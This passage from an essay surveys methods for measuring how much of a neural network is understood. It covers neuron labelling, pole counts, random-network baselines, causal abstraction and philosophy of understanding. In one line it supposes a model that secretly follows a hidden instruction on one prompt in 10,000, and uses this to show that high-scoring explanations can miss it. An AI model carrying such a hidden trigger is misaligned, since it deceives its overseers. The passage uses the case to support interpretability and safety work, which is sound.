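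He also retrained the network with architectural changes designed to help deep layers learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer made sense to him, but he found 99% to 100% of them easy to interpret in the improved version, which had the same size and training data. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition occurs when networks run out of neurons, the small versions should have had neurons that mixed unrelated things. Instead, he found that they had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car where a large version had several for specific cars. This is probably his best evidence against superposition in vision models, although he was testing his own hypothesis and judged for himself which neurons were easy to interpret.

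### Recursive generalization

Some neurons still respond to several things, and Cammarata attributes most of these cases to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that responds to one thing comes to respond to related things, and then to things related to those. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated.

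Superposition and recursive generalization both predict neurons with more than one meaning. Under superposition the meanings are grouped arbitrarily, but under recursive generalization each meaning has some connection to the one it grew from. A researcher can find that connection by following the neuron through training.

The connection between the things a neuron responds to is sometimes hard to see. In a case thezvi quotes, a neuron responded mostly to "pr", but also to web addresses encoded in Base64 and to some Bengali. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but when he decoded the addresses, they contained words beginning with "pr".

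There is no agreed limit on what counts as "related". A determined auditor can connect many pairs of things in three steps, as "iy" connects to "do it yourself". One control would be to mix the strongest examples from two unrelated neurons and see how often the same auditor finds a single job for the mixture. If that happened often, a high share of single-job neurons would mainly reflect the auditor's ability to find connections.

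### Counting poles

Cammarata's best-known figure comes from Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, and it counts neuron poles. In such models, a neuron calculates two weighted sums, called the gate and the up value. A fixed function leaves large positive gate values almost unchanged and turns negative ones into small negative numbers, and the neuron multiplies the result by the up value. With a gate of 4, the activation is about 7.9 if the up value is 2 and about −7.9 if it is −2. The neuron therefore has two poles, positive and negative, and both can be strongly active. The activation of a GPT-2 XL neuron can go only slightly below zero, so in practice that neuron has one pole.

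Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. The model has about 1.6 million neurons, and hence 3.3 million poles, so the last group contains roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles. He found similar results in other models, including some with trillions of parameters.

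Counting poles (the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation) instead of neurons can make a network look easier to interpret. Suppose each of ten neurons responds to one thing when positive and to a different thing when negative. Each of the 20 poles then has a single meaning, even though every neuron has two. Now suppose we allow a neuron one meaning for each sign, and 18 of the 20 poles have a single meaning. Nine neurons meet this standard if the other two poles belong to the same neuron, and eight do if they belong to different neurons.

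The audits relied on AI tools to collect and judge examples, and a note in the essay describes one mistake. A tool labeled a neuron that responds to the Titanic as also having some unrelated functions. When Cammarata's team looked more closely, they found that the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next. The tool missed this because it used only the text before each activation. Cammarata says that most of the supposedly unrelated functions turn out to be related when examined in depth.

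The same note explains that the percentage depends on whether the auditor includes weak activations. The Titanic neuron responds weakly to sea voyages in general, steam engines and other technologies of the period. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. An auditor who includes weak activations will therefore find that each neuron responds to more things. Counting only strong activations, Cammarata estimates that about 97% of neurons in the smaller samples he has studied closely are not arbitrary mixtures. He doesn't think a single score is very important, and kept one in the essay because early readers felt lost without it.

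### From 1.7% to 90%

The essay's readers naturally compared the new percentage with the old one, but almost everything about the count had changed.

| | GPT-2 XL, 2023 | GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Qwen3-32B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Neuron | Neuron | Pole |
| Units examined | All 307,200 | Random sample of 500 | Preliminary audits |
| Labelling | GPT-4 | Cammarata with newer AI tools | Cammarata's team with newer AI tools |
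| Test | Explanation scores above 0.7 | One main meaning | One main job |
| Result | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

The middle column is the most informative because it covers the same network as the first. Random sampling can't explain the difference between them, since with a sample of 500, the true share would normally lie within about 4 percentage points of 70%. The other 68 points must therefore come from better explanations and a different test.

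Nobody can say how much of the 68-point gain comes from better explanations and how much from the change of standard. The example neuron with activations of 10, 2 and 1 fails the 2023 test but passes the 2026 test with the same explanation. To separate the two causes, someone would have to score the new explanations for GPT-2 XL with the old simulation test. Most of the gain would be real by the original standard if 40% scored above 0.7, but most would come from the change of standard if only 3% did.

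The 20-point difference between GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B is also hard to interpret. Cammarata expects larger models to have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise, which would explain a rise, but the GPT-2 XL figure is a share of neurons and the Qwen3-32B figure is a share of poles.

### Objections and replies

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a neuron with a single meaning. Several of its examples still look polysemantic to him, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

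Cammarata partly anticipates the complaint about definitions. He accepts that the exact percentage depends on what counts as one thing, such as whether an auditor groups similar idioms in two languages, but he doubts that this matters much. He cares about why things share a neuron. This is a reasonable defence of the theory of recursive generalization, but not of the 90% figure, which is a count of neuron poles with "one main job" and can't be more precise than that phrase.

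Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review. Cammarata conceded to the magazine that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Nanda makes the same point with the example about pointed objects and socks.

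### Testing descriptions on a modern model

Potts had complained in part that evidence was missing, and some of it was published in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, studied a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

Tigges and colleagues judged a neuron by how the network uses it rather than by whether its examples look alike. For each strong activation, they traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons used it. They grouped activations with similar causes and uses into what they call modes. One neuron, for instance, has a common mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one with far more causal effect than the others. This criterion depends less on an auditor's sense of what belongs together, and it led to a more modest claim than the essay's title. They write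 that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and that their picture "is not that every neuron means one thing".

AI agents wrote a description of each neuron by running experiments on it. In one test of the descriptions, a judge model that had read only the description could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In another, AI agents could use a description to write new passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

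The 95% is easier to reach than it sounds, because random text is easy to rule out. Suppose a neuron responds only to Colorado, but its description is "American states". A test uses 100 passages about Colorado and 100 random ones, four of which mention some other state. The judge gets 196 of the 200 right, or 98%, even though the description would be wrong about every passage on Texas. Adding passages about other states would expose the error, but someone has to think of including them.

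In a stricter test, the researchers ablated a neuron and then put back activations that a model had simulated from the neuron's description alone. This undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. Bricken and colleagues had proposed a similar test for autoencoder features in 2023 but found it too resource-intensive to run at scale. The result applies to one neuron at a time and only to strong activations, so it doesn't show how well the network would run if simulations replaced all its neurons at once.

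### What a good label can leave out

Most explanations start from a neuron's strongest activations, but most of its activations are weak. Whether this matters depends on how an activation's effect grows with its size. For example, a neuron might reach 10 on one token in a thousand and 0.2 on 200 of the others. If the effect is proportional to the activation, the weak activations together have four times the effect of the strong one (40 against 10). If the effect grows with the square, the strong activation has more than 12 times the effect of the weak ones combined (100 against 8).

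Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when they are above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd. In the same study, removing most of the neurons in the model's specialised sub-networks raised loss by 2.9%, which also suggests that weak activations matter much less than strong ones. But the test left intact a sub-network that processes every token. Counting that sub-network, inneratom-ai calculates that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons.

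inneratom-ai also looked at why neurons in these sub-networks seem so selective. A neuron there only ever sees the tokens that a component called the router has sent to its sub-network. In two other models of this type, sorting the tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective as the router did. Some of the order that an auditor finds in a neuron may therefore come from the sorting that happens before the neuron. inneratom-ai has not yet checked this in the model that Goodfire tested, where the router depends less on which token it receives. A labelling study to test the 90% directly is also still to come.

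A label can also correctly describe what activates a neuron and still be wrong about what the neuron does. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang et al., 2023) applied two tests to OpenAI's explanations. The first checked whether a neuron was active on all the text that fitted its explanation and on no other text. The second replaced the neuron's activation with one from a sentence about a different concept, which should change what the model does next if the neuron represents the concept in its explanation. Even the highest-scoring explanations had high error rates on the first test, and their neurons had little or no causal effect on the second.

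The neurons may still have done something. Several may carry the same information, as the backup heads do in the circuit for choosing between names, so that changing one makes no difference. But an auditor who labelled such a neuron "Colorado" could not conclude that the model uses it to answer questions about Colorado.

A neuron's output is easier to describe than its input. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that each neuron multiplies its activation by one fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the model's running total. A neuron that responds to both Colorado and tornadoes adds the same thing for either one, if its activation has the same sign, and later parts of the model have to use the context to tell them apart. Shone and Dunlap report that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once.

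They also used labelled neurons, chosen from their descriptions and examples, to detect harmful text and steer a model's behaviour. This generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons could steer the model about as well as trained methods. The steering result is better evidence of causal effect than Huang and colleagues found, and it comes from newer models and neurons selected partly for what they contribute to the output.

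Some researchers have tried to guarantee that a label is right. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ge Yan and colleagues treat labelling as machine learning in reverse, because the search is for a concept that fits a known network instead of a network that fits a known concept. They can therefore adapt results about how well a trained network will do on new data to put a limit on how far a label's score on a sample may be from its true score. The guarantee holds for new data of the same kind as the sample.

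This restriction matters for safety because a label that fits ordinary text perfectly may fail in situations that nobody has tested. Researchers began to study the insides of language models partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in such situations, as testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*.

### Hilton's 0.01%

Jacob Hilton estimated that less than 0.01% is understood, which is almost four orders of magnitude below Cammarata's estimate. He also thought the essay would give people outside the field unrealistic ideas about it, according to Newsroom America. The press accounts give neither a unit nor a calculation for his number.

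Hilton was probably not counting labelled neurons. In GPT-2 XL, 0.01% would be 31 neurons. In 2023, by its strictest count, OpenAI's automated method found 86 whose explanations scored above 0.9 on random text. The models Hilton had in mind are newer and larger, but neuron descriptions have also improved since then, and it is hard to think of a test that would reject 99.99% of these descriptions.

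Hilton's 0.01% makes more sense as a share of the interactions between neurons. GPT-2 XL has 47 billion pairs of neurons, and 0.01% of them would be 4.7 million, far more than anyone has explained. Head Topics reports a related objection, that a full understanding has to show how neurons connect to form circuits. If the figure refers to interactions, Cammarata and Hilton could both be right. Hilton may also have meant only "almost nothing", without counting anything.

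### Genes of unknown function

Biologists have had lists of parts with unknown functions for much longer. In 2016, Clyde Hutchison and colleagues reduced a bacterium's genome to 473 genes, close to the smallest set with which it could live and grow in the laboratory. They could not assign a specific function to 149 of these genes, or 32%. For some of the 149, they knew the general activity, such as carrying a substance across the cell's membrane, but not which substance. They knew the cell needed these genes because it died or grew slowly without them. Ablation can similarly show that a network needs a neuron without showing why.

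In 2023, João Rocha, Satish Arcot Jayaram and colleagues described their Unknome database, which replaces the yes-or-no count with a graded one. It groups each protein with its counterparts in other species and gives it a "knownness" score based on how many functions biologists have recorded for it and how good the evidence is. The score measures recorded knowledge, so a well-studied protein will rank high even if much about it is still unknown.

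The researchers then chose 260 little-known genes that flies and humans share, and switched them off in flies. Some of the flies died, and others had problems with fertility, movement or resistance to stress. A gene's obscurity was a poor guide to its importance, so the 2% to 4% of neuron poles that Cammarata doesn't understand may also be important.

Rocha and colleagues also warned that wrong annotations can hide how much biologists don't know. Automated labelling of neurons carries the same risk, because a model asked to explain a neuron nearly always returns an explanation. Databases at least mark genes of unknown function as unknown, whereas a wrongly labelled neuron looks the same in a list as a correctly labelled one.

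## Can an explanation score high without giving understanding?

Anyone who has a network's weights can make an exact copy of it. The copy gives the same output as the original for every input, so if we accept it as an explanation of the original's behaviour, it scores 100% whatever baseline and test texts we choose. It also has the same parts with the same connections, so it passes any test that compares the insides of the two networks. But someone who doesn't understand the original won't understand the copy either.

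Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) give a small example of a high score without understanding in *System Identification of Neural Systems*. They compared the activations of pairs of image-recognition networks on a scale with a maximum of 1. The pair with identical weights scored 1, a result the researchers call trivial.

One reply to the copy objection is to count only explanations that a person can follow. Nobody can follow 32 billion weights, so the copy would not count. Replacing most of a language model with readable rules, while still predicting text nearly as well, would be a great deal of progress, because nobody knows how to write such a program by hand. A high score would then be good evidence of understanding, though not proof.

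The reply is weaker for tasks that people already know how to do. They may predict the network's outputs without knowing how it works, like the schoolchild who can add. The explanation therefore also has to pass a test of the network's internal workings, such as causal scrubbing. An explanation can also score high but miss the part that matters most. Suppose a model follows a hidden instruction on one prompt in 10,000. An explanation that is perfect on all the other prompts could score 99.99% and miss the instruction.

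An explanation can score high on most measures in use, such as variance explained and loss recovered, even if nobody can follow it. Researchers have tested how far such scores and methods can mislead by trying them on systems whose workings they already know.

### A neuroscientist's tools on a computer chip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. It has 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches). Engineers had reconstructed all its connections from microscope images and built a simulation accurate enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated three of these, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

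Many computer science students learn how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into signals that switch other parts on or off. An arithmetic unit might then add two numbers held in small stores called registers. Each of these parts is made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the methods would lead anyone towards this description.

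Jonas and Kording began with the wiring diagram. An earlier study had sorted some of the transistors into types by their connections, and found one type that stores information and another that controls three of the registers. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the sorting did not come close to explaining how the chip runs a program. The diagram was mainly useful for building the simulation. The simulation reproduces the state of every transistor, but Jonas and Kording still had to do all the work of explaining the chip, as we would expect from the copy objection.

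Next they removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any of the other 385 stopped only one or two games. A transistor in this last group would be part of something like an adder, which one game happened to need while starting and another didn't. The ablation results correctly show that the transistor is necessary for the game, but the obvious label for it, a "Donkey Kong transistor", would be wrong.

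Jonas and Kording also looked for transistors that respond to something particular, as a V1 neuron responds to an edge. A few switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed. Jonas and Kording knew that the five examples they picked had no direct role in setting that brightness, and suspected that the relationship came from differences between stages of the game.

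Methods that analyze many transistors at once did little better. Activity averaged over regions of the chip had rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but the rhythms were by-products of the calculations. Pairs of transistors were only weakly correlated, yet a model that treated all of them as independent gave very poor predictions of how often many would switch on together.

Another method, Granger causality, tests whether adding one region's past activity improves predictions of another region's activity beyond those made from the second region's own past. It correctly identified the influence of the registers on the accumulator, which holds results, and of the decoders on the chip's status bits. But when the chip ran Donkey Kong, the method also indicated communication between two independent parts of the decoder, and when it ran Pitfall, the method missed the accumulator's influence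 on the registers.

Finally, they summarised the activity of all the transistors with six time-varying signals and compared these with 25 known signals in the chip. Some matched the clock that synchronises the chip's operations, and one matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The chip does use both of these, and in a brain, a match like this would usually count as evidence that the brain uses the matched signal. But these matches explain little about how the chip carries out an instruction.

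Jonas and Kording agree that a processor differs from a brain, since neurons are noisier than transistors and have far more inputs, and evolution doesn't design things as engineers do. But they argue that most of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, because it has one kind of part, behaves the same way every time and allows any experiment.

A second objection is that the same methods might have revealed more if Jonas and Kording had chosen better tasks. Starting a video game uses many of the chip's functions at once, and they concede that removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. Neuroscientists try to design tasks that isolate one function for this reason, though Jonas and Kording think this is extremely difficult in a brain.

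### Picking out the right network

Han and colleagues asked a narrower question about the scores used to compare artificial networks with brains. If one of the candidate networks had the brain's design, would it get the highest score?

The scores for real brains don't help much, because they hardly differ between networks. In three areas of the monkey visual system beyond V1, the scores of networks with very different designs had a standard deviation of less than 0.03, on a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation. Either all the designs are about equally good models of these areas, or the score is too insensitive to show which are better.

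To find out, the researchers replaced the brain with an artificial network and recorded 3,000 neurons in each layer, without noise. They compared this target network with six candidate networks of different designs, one of which always had the same design as the target. That candidate had usually started training from different random weights, so it wasn't a copy. They fitted a weighted sum of each candidate's activations to each target neuron, as researchers do with brain recordings.

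The right design got the highest score for most layers, but a wrong one did for several layers in three of the six targets. In one case, CORnet-S, which has feedback connections, was the best match for ResNet18, in which signals only run forwards. A neuroscientist with these results would have concluded that the "brain" had feedback. Unlike the score inflated by sentence length in the language studies, the score here was accurate, but the conclusion about the design was wrong.

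A second kind of score measures whether images that produce similar activations in one network also do so in the other. It identified the right design for every target, though some wrong designs scored nearly as high. It worked better still when the researchers included every neuron in the target. Photographs and pictures of objects separated the designs better than textures and noise did, even in early layers, for which neuroscientists often use textures and noise.

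Models of the brain are unlikely to match it in every detail, so Han and colleagues also tried to identify just the target's general type of network. They compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 transformers, none of which had the target's exact design. For many layers, the two groups' scores didn't differ significantly, so a scientist who tested only a few networks could easily have picked the wrong group.

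Better scores may not solve this. AlexNet, an early convolutional network, predicts brain recordings about as well as it predicts a second AlexNet. If the right design can't score much higher than today's models, ranking models by score won't identify it. Han and colleagues suggest experiments that test for one difference between designs. For example, to find out whether neurons combine distant parts of a picture, an experimenter could change two distant parts together and look for an effect that neither change has alone.

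Researchers who study circuits can also test their methods on transformers whose correct circuits are known because their weights come from a known program. Three automatic search methods found the right circuits in Miller and colleagues' version of this test, once the answer key matched the type of ablation. That is a better result than the processor study's. But a compiled transformer presumably has few of the backup parts and leftovers that training produces in a model like GPT-2. A method that passes the test might therefore still fail on a trained network, though failing the test would be strong evidence against a method.

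### Features in an untrained network

If a method reveals what a network has learned, it should find much less in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this check on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using open language models from the Pythia family with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

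They compared each trained model with several randomized versions. One was the model before training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average and spread, either throughout the model or everywhere except in the lists of numbers that represent tokens. As a control, they kept the trained weights but fed the model new random numbers for every token, even when a token was repeated. They trained autoencoders on all of these and had a language model label a random sample of 100 features from each.

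To test a label, a language model read passages with some tokens marked and used the label to predict whether the marked tokens activate the feature. The score is the chance that it ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gets 0.5. For the largest model studied, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The control scored close to 0.5, so the test gives a low score when there is nothing consistent to describe. Reconstruction scores such as variance explained were also broadly similar for trained and random networks.

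Loss recovered can't serve as a comparison here, because a random network predicts text very badly with or without its real activations, so there is hardly any performance to recover.

Two measures did distinguish the trained networks from the random ones. In the smallest models, labels for random networks scored noticeably lower than labels for trained ones, which agrees with what Bricken and colleagues found in their one-layer model. The other measure was entropy, which here describes how widely a feature's activity is spread over different tokens. A feature active only on "the" has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones, as expected if features in later layers respond to ideas that many words can express. In the random networks, it was usually lower and didn't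 rise in this way.

So the random networks' features were mostly detectors for one word or a few. Heap and colleagues suggest that much of the order comes from the text. A given word occurs rarely, and a random network may pass that pattern along or even strengthen it. On this view, a label such as "the word 'serendipitous'" may be a perfectly true description of a random network's feature. It becomes misleading only when someone offers it as evidence of what training has produced. (An earlier study of transformers that play chess did find much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones, perhaps because the important ideas in chess don't correspond to rare symbols.)

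The random network can also serve as the baseline in the coverage formula. Suppose labels score 0.80 for a trained network and 0.75 for a random one. The trained network's labels achieve 60% of the possible improvement over guessing, which scores 0.5, but only 20% of the possible improvement over the random network's score.

### Maps that make any algorithm fit

A label describes one feature, but researchers also make claims about the whole method a network uses to solve a task. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents a theory for testing such claims, partly to guard against "just-so" stories unrelated to what happens inside the network. An algorithm counts as an abstraction of a network if changing a step in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

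For example, a network might receive four items and have to report whether two comparisons give the same result. The first comparison is whether the first two items are equal, and the second is whether the last two are equal. One possible algorithm works out each comparison and then checks whether the results match. For the input A, A, B, C, the first comparison is true and the second is false, so the answer is "no". For D, E, F, F, the first comparison is false. If we put that result in place of the first comparison's result in the run on A, A, B, C, both comparisons are false and the answer becomes "yes". The experimenter makes the corresponding swap in the network and checks whether its answer also changes to "yes". The score is the share of such swaps for which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

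The experimenter has to decide which part of the network corresponds to "the first comparison", and that part needn't be a set of neurons. She can apply a reversible transformation, called the alignment map, to a layer's activations, swap some of the resulting numbers, and then reverse the transformation. A linear map can pick out directions in the activations, and a nonlinear one can pick out much more complicated patterns.

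Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map may be as complicated as we like, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof has five premises:

- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as all finite texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
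- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network gives the right answers.

The first holds for text and digital images. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights, if we ignore numerical rounding. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce all their possible outputs in practice.

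Roughly, the theorem works because each layer's activations identify the input. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore recover the input, compute what the algorithm would output, and set the activations to produce that answer. The experimenter then credits the network with a computation that the map performed.

The theorem proves only that such a map exists, and researchers might never find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps on a task that requires choosing between two names. The algorithm's one intermediate step was to determine the order in which the names appear. With a nonlinear map, the algorithm fitted Pythia models with random weights perfectly, at every size they tried. It also fitted the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task, though less well. So the fifth premise isn't always necessary in practice.

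The natural response is to restrict the maps, and linear maps did give much more sensible results in the larger models. In the model with 410 million parameters, they scored nearly perfectly only after full training, and their scores roughly followed the model's own improvement at the task. But they sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that even a linear map can learn some of the task itself.

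Restricting the maps to linear ones is justified only if the network stores the relevant information linearly, and there is evidence that some networks store some information nonlinearly. In the task with two comparisons, linear maps scored much lower in the network's third layer than in the earlier ones. The third layer may no longer keep the comparisons separate, or it may keep them in a nonlinear form. Nonlinear maps scored well in all three layers, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because a powerful enough map also scored over 80% on a random network. Another possible restriction is to penalise complicated maps, but researchers would need to agree on how to measure complication.

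Testing on new cases also helps. When the test sentences contained names that hadn't occurred in training, the nonlinear maps scored low, so they had presumably learned something about the particular names. Sutter and colleagues advise choosing the restriction case by case, and admit that they can't justify their own preference for linear maps. Their results are a good reason to distrust a high score from a powerful map unless the same kind of map scores low on a random network and the original score stays high on new inputs.

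### Many explanations of one small network

Simple maps don't guarantee a single answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to calculate XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list all its circuits.

There are several ways to calculate XOR. One is to check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then answer 1 if at least one is but not both. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then answer 1 if either check is true. The two methods always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ.

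Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that calculated XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then assigned a logical step to each neuron in a circuit, requiring only that the steps fit the neurons' activations and one another. Each circuit had about 536 such interpretations on average, or more than 45,000 in total. They also started from just two algorithms and, by swapping activations, found 159 different places in the network where one or the other fitted perfectly.

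Some of the interpretations come from the choice of threshold for counting a neuron as "on". Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. With a threshold of 0.5, the neuron detects that at least one input is 1, and with a threshold of 1.5, it detects that both are. When several neurons allow such a choice, the number of possible interpretations multiplies. But the neuron arguably carries both pieces of information, so some of the 45,000 interpretations may be different descriptions of one mechanism. Many of the 85 circuits may likewise differ by only a connection or two. The two ways of calculating XOR are harder to dismiss, because they describe the network as taking different steps.

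The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models might be different, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should explain why.

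They also tried preferring the simplest explanation, but this didn't narrow the choice to one. They weren't sure that it should. If one explanation needs one more neuron than another, that seems a poor reason to reject it.

If two incompatible explanations of a network both score 100%, how much that matters depends on what they are for. Someone who wants to predict or change the network's output can use any explanation that lets them do so reliably. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that start from different quantities and make the same predictions. But someone who wants to know which steps the network takes still doesn't have an answer. They need a test for which the two explanations give different predictions, such as new inputs or a change to the network that neither was built to fit.

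### How much does an explanation rule out?

If a random network earns a good score, or a map can fit any algorithm, the method would have succeeded almost regardless of what was in the system being studied. Economists can measure this problem with a score called restrictiveness, which *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* pairs with completeness.

To calculate it, the economists invent many sets of data at random, subject to a few sensible rules, and fit the theory to each one as well as they can:

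restrictiveness = average of (theory's error / error of a naive rule)

A theory that can fit anything scores 0, and one that never improves on the naive rule scores 1. To score prospect theory, the economists generated 100 sets of answers at random to the question of what sure sum a lottery is worth, requiring that each sum lie between the two prizes and that a better lottery never be worth less. The theory's average error on these answers was 29% of the naive rule's, a score of 0.29. So prospect theory is 95% complete for real people, but would also have been about 71% complete for people who answered at random within those rules.

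The theory has one adjustable setting for how people value money and two for how they weigh probabilities. Fixing some of them gives simpler versions. The last column combines the two measures in one of the ways that the paper suggests, by subtracting the incomplete part from the restrictiveness:

| Adjustable settings | Completeness | Restrictiveness | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
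| Money and one for probability | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Both for probability | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Money only | 0.18 | 0.81 | −0.01 |

The full theory is the most complete, but the version with only the two probability settings fits almost as well and rules out much more. The second and third versions have the same number of settings, yet the third fits better and rules out more, so counting a theory's settings is a poor way to judge its flexibility.

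For neural networks, the random versions can serve as the invented data. Suppose one method explains 95% of a trained network and 90% of a random one, while another explains 80% and 20%. The first method has a restrictiveness of 0.10 and a combined score of 0.05. The second has a lower ordinary score, but its restrictiveness is 0.80 and its combined score is 0.60. Sutter and colleagues' most powerful maps would have a restrictiveness close to 0 on the name task.

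The result depends on which invented data we choose. When the economists slightly changed the distribution of their random answers, prospect theory's restrictiveness ranged from 0.17 to 0.41. With three-prize lotteries, it was 0.50. Random weights are also a fairly easy comparison. A method might do badly on them but fit every trained network equally well, including networks that solve the task in different ways. A better comparison would include some of those trained networks.

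Restrictiveness only partly resolves the copy objection. The method of copying fits any network, so its restrictiveness is 0. But a finished copy would be wrong about nearly every network except the one it copies, so scored by itself, it rules out as much as any explanation could.

*Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* offers a way to avoid this problem, because it scores a theory before anyone fits it to the data. With settings that earlier researchers considered plausible, prospect theory reaches 66% of the completeness it has when fitted. Expected utility, an older theory of choice under risk, reaches 85%, and a third theory, disappointment aversion, reaches only 3%. A copy could not score under this rule, since nobody can make one before seeing the network. The explanation of how GPT-2 small chooses between two names would get credit only for what it correctly predicted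 about other models.

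## When does one person understand a system better than another?

Suppose Ana and Ben study the same network of 1,000 neurons, which answers questions about short texts. Ana can label 900 of the neurons but can't say how any of them interact. Ben can trace how the network chooses between two names, following each step from text to answer through 50 neurons. He knows nothing about the other 950. Measured by the number of neurons, Ana understands 90% of the network and Ben 5%, but only Ben can explain something the network does.

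Philosophers distinguish explanatory understanding, of why or how something happens, from objectual understanding, of a subject such as Roman history. Ben has explanatory understanding of why the network answers "Mary". Anyone who claims to understand 90% of a network is claiming objectual understanding. The main accounts of degrees of understanding rank Ben higher on this one behaviour, but most of them give no clear ranking for the whole network.

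### Correct explanations and the relations between them

In *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, Khalifa defines a fact's explanatory nexus as the correct explanations of that fact and the relations between them. According to his Nexus Principle, a person who grasps the nexus more completely than another understands the fact better, other things being equal. A person's grasp becomes more complete as she learns more explanations and relations, more important ones, or more detail about them.

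The relations matter because the same parts can be connected in different ways. If two neurons both affect an answer, the first may act only through the second, each may act separately, or a third neuron may drive both. Ana's labels would be the same in all three cases. Ben could tell the first two cases apart, because removing the second neuron would cancel the first neuron's effect only if the first acts through the second.

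Ben understands better why the network answers "Mary", since Ana has no explanation. Ana usually understands better why a particular neuron is active, because "the text mentions Colorado" is a correct explanation and Ben has none for most neurons. For the network as a whole, she has more explanations and he has more of the relations, so other things are not equal. Khalifa accepts that such comparisons may have no clear answer, although the context sometimes determines which difference matters. For example, his understanding of why his car moves is good enough for driving it in Vermont, but not by the standards of a repair shop.

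Khalifa, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences*, write that understanding improves "in proportion to the amount of correct explanatory information" a person has. They give no unit for measuring that amount, and the earlier book warns against thinking of completeness in quantitative terms. Most of the book's comparisons are between people who share the same information, except that one of them knows something extra. Someone who knew everything that Ana and Ben know would rank above them both, and we wouldn't need a unit to tell.

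A person also understands a system better as their beliefs about it come to resemble scientific knowledge, which requires considering plausible rival explanations and comparing them by the best available methods. If Ana has tested her labels against alternatives and Ben has accepted the first circuit that fitted, Ana understands the system better in this respect.

### Complete and connected knowledge

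Kelp (2015), in *Understanding Phenomena*, defines how well a person understands something by how close she comes to an ideal. In the ideal case, she knows everything there is to know about it and bases each of her beliefs on the facts that support or explain it.

Kelp uses the example of a piece of litmus paper that turns from blue to red to show why connecting facts matters. A man learns that a liquid turned the paper red, that only acids do this, that the liquid was an acid, and that the paper turned red because of the acid. But he learns each fact from a different source, in a different language, and never puts them together. Kelp thinks that the man has little or no understanding, and that learning all the other facts in the same way would hardly help.

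Ana's 900 labels are a similar collection. They also make up less than 90% of Kelp's ideal, because "everything there is to know" includes how the neurons interact.

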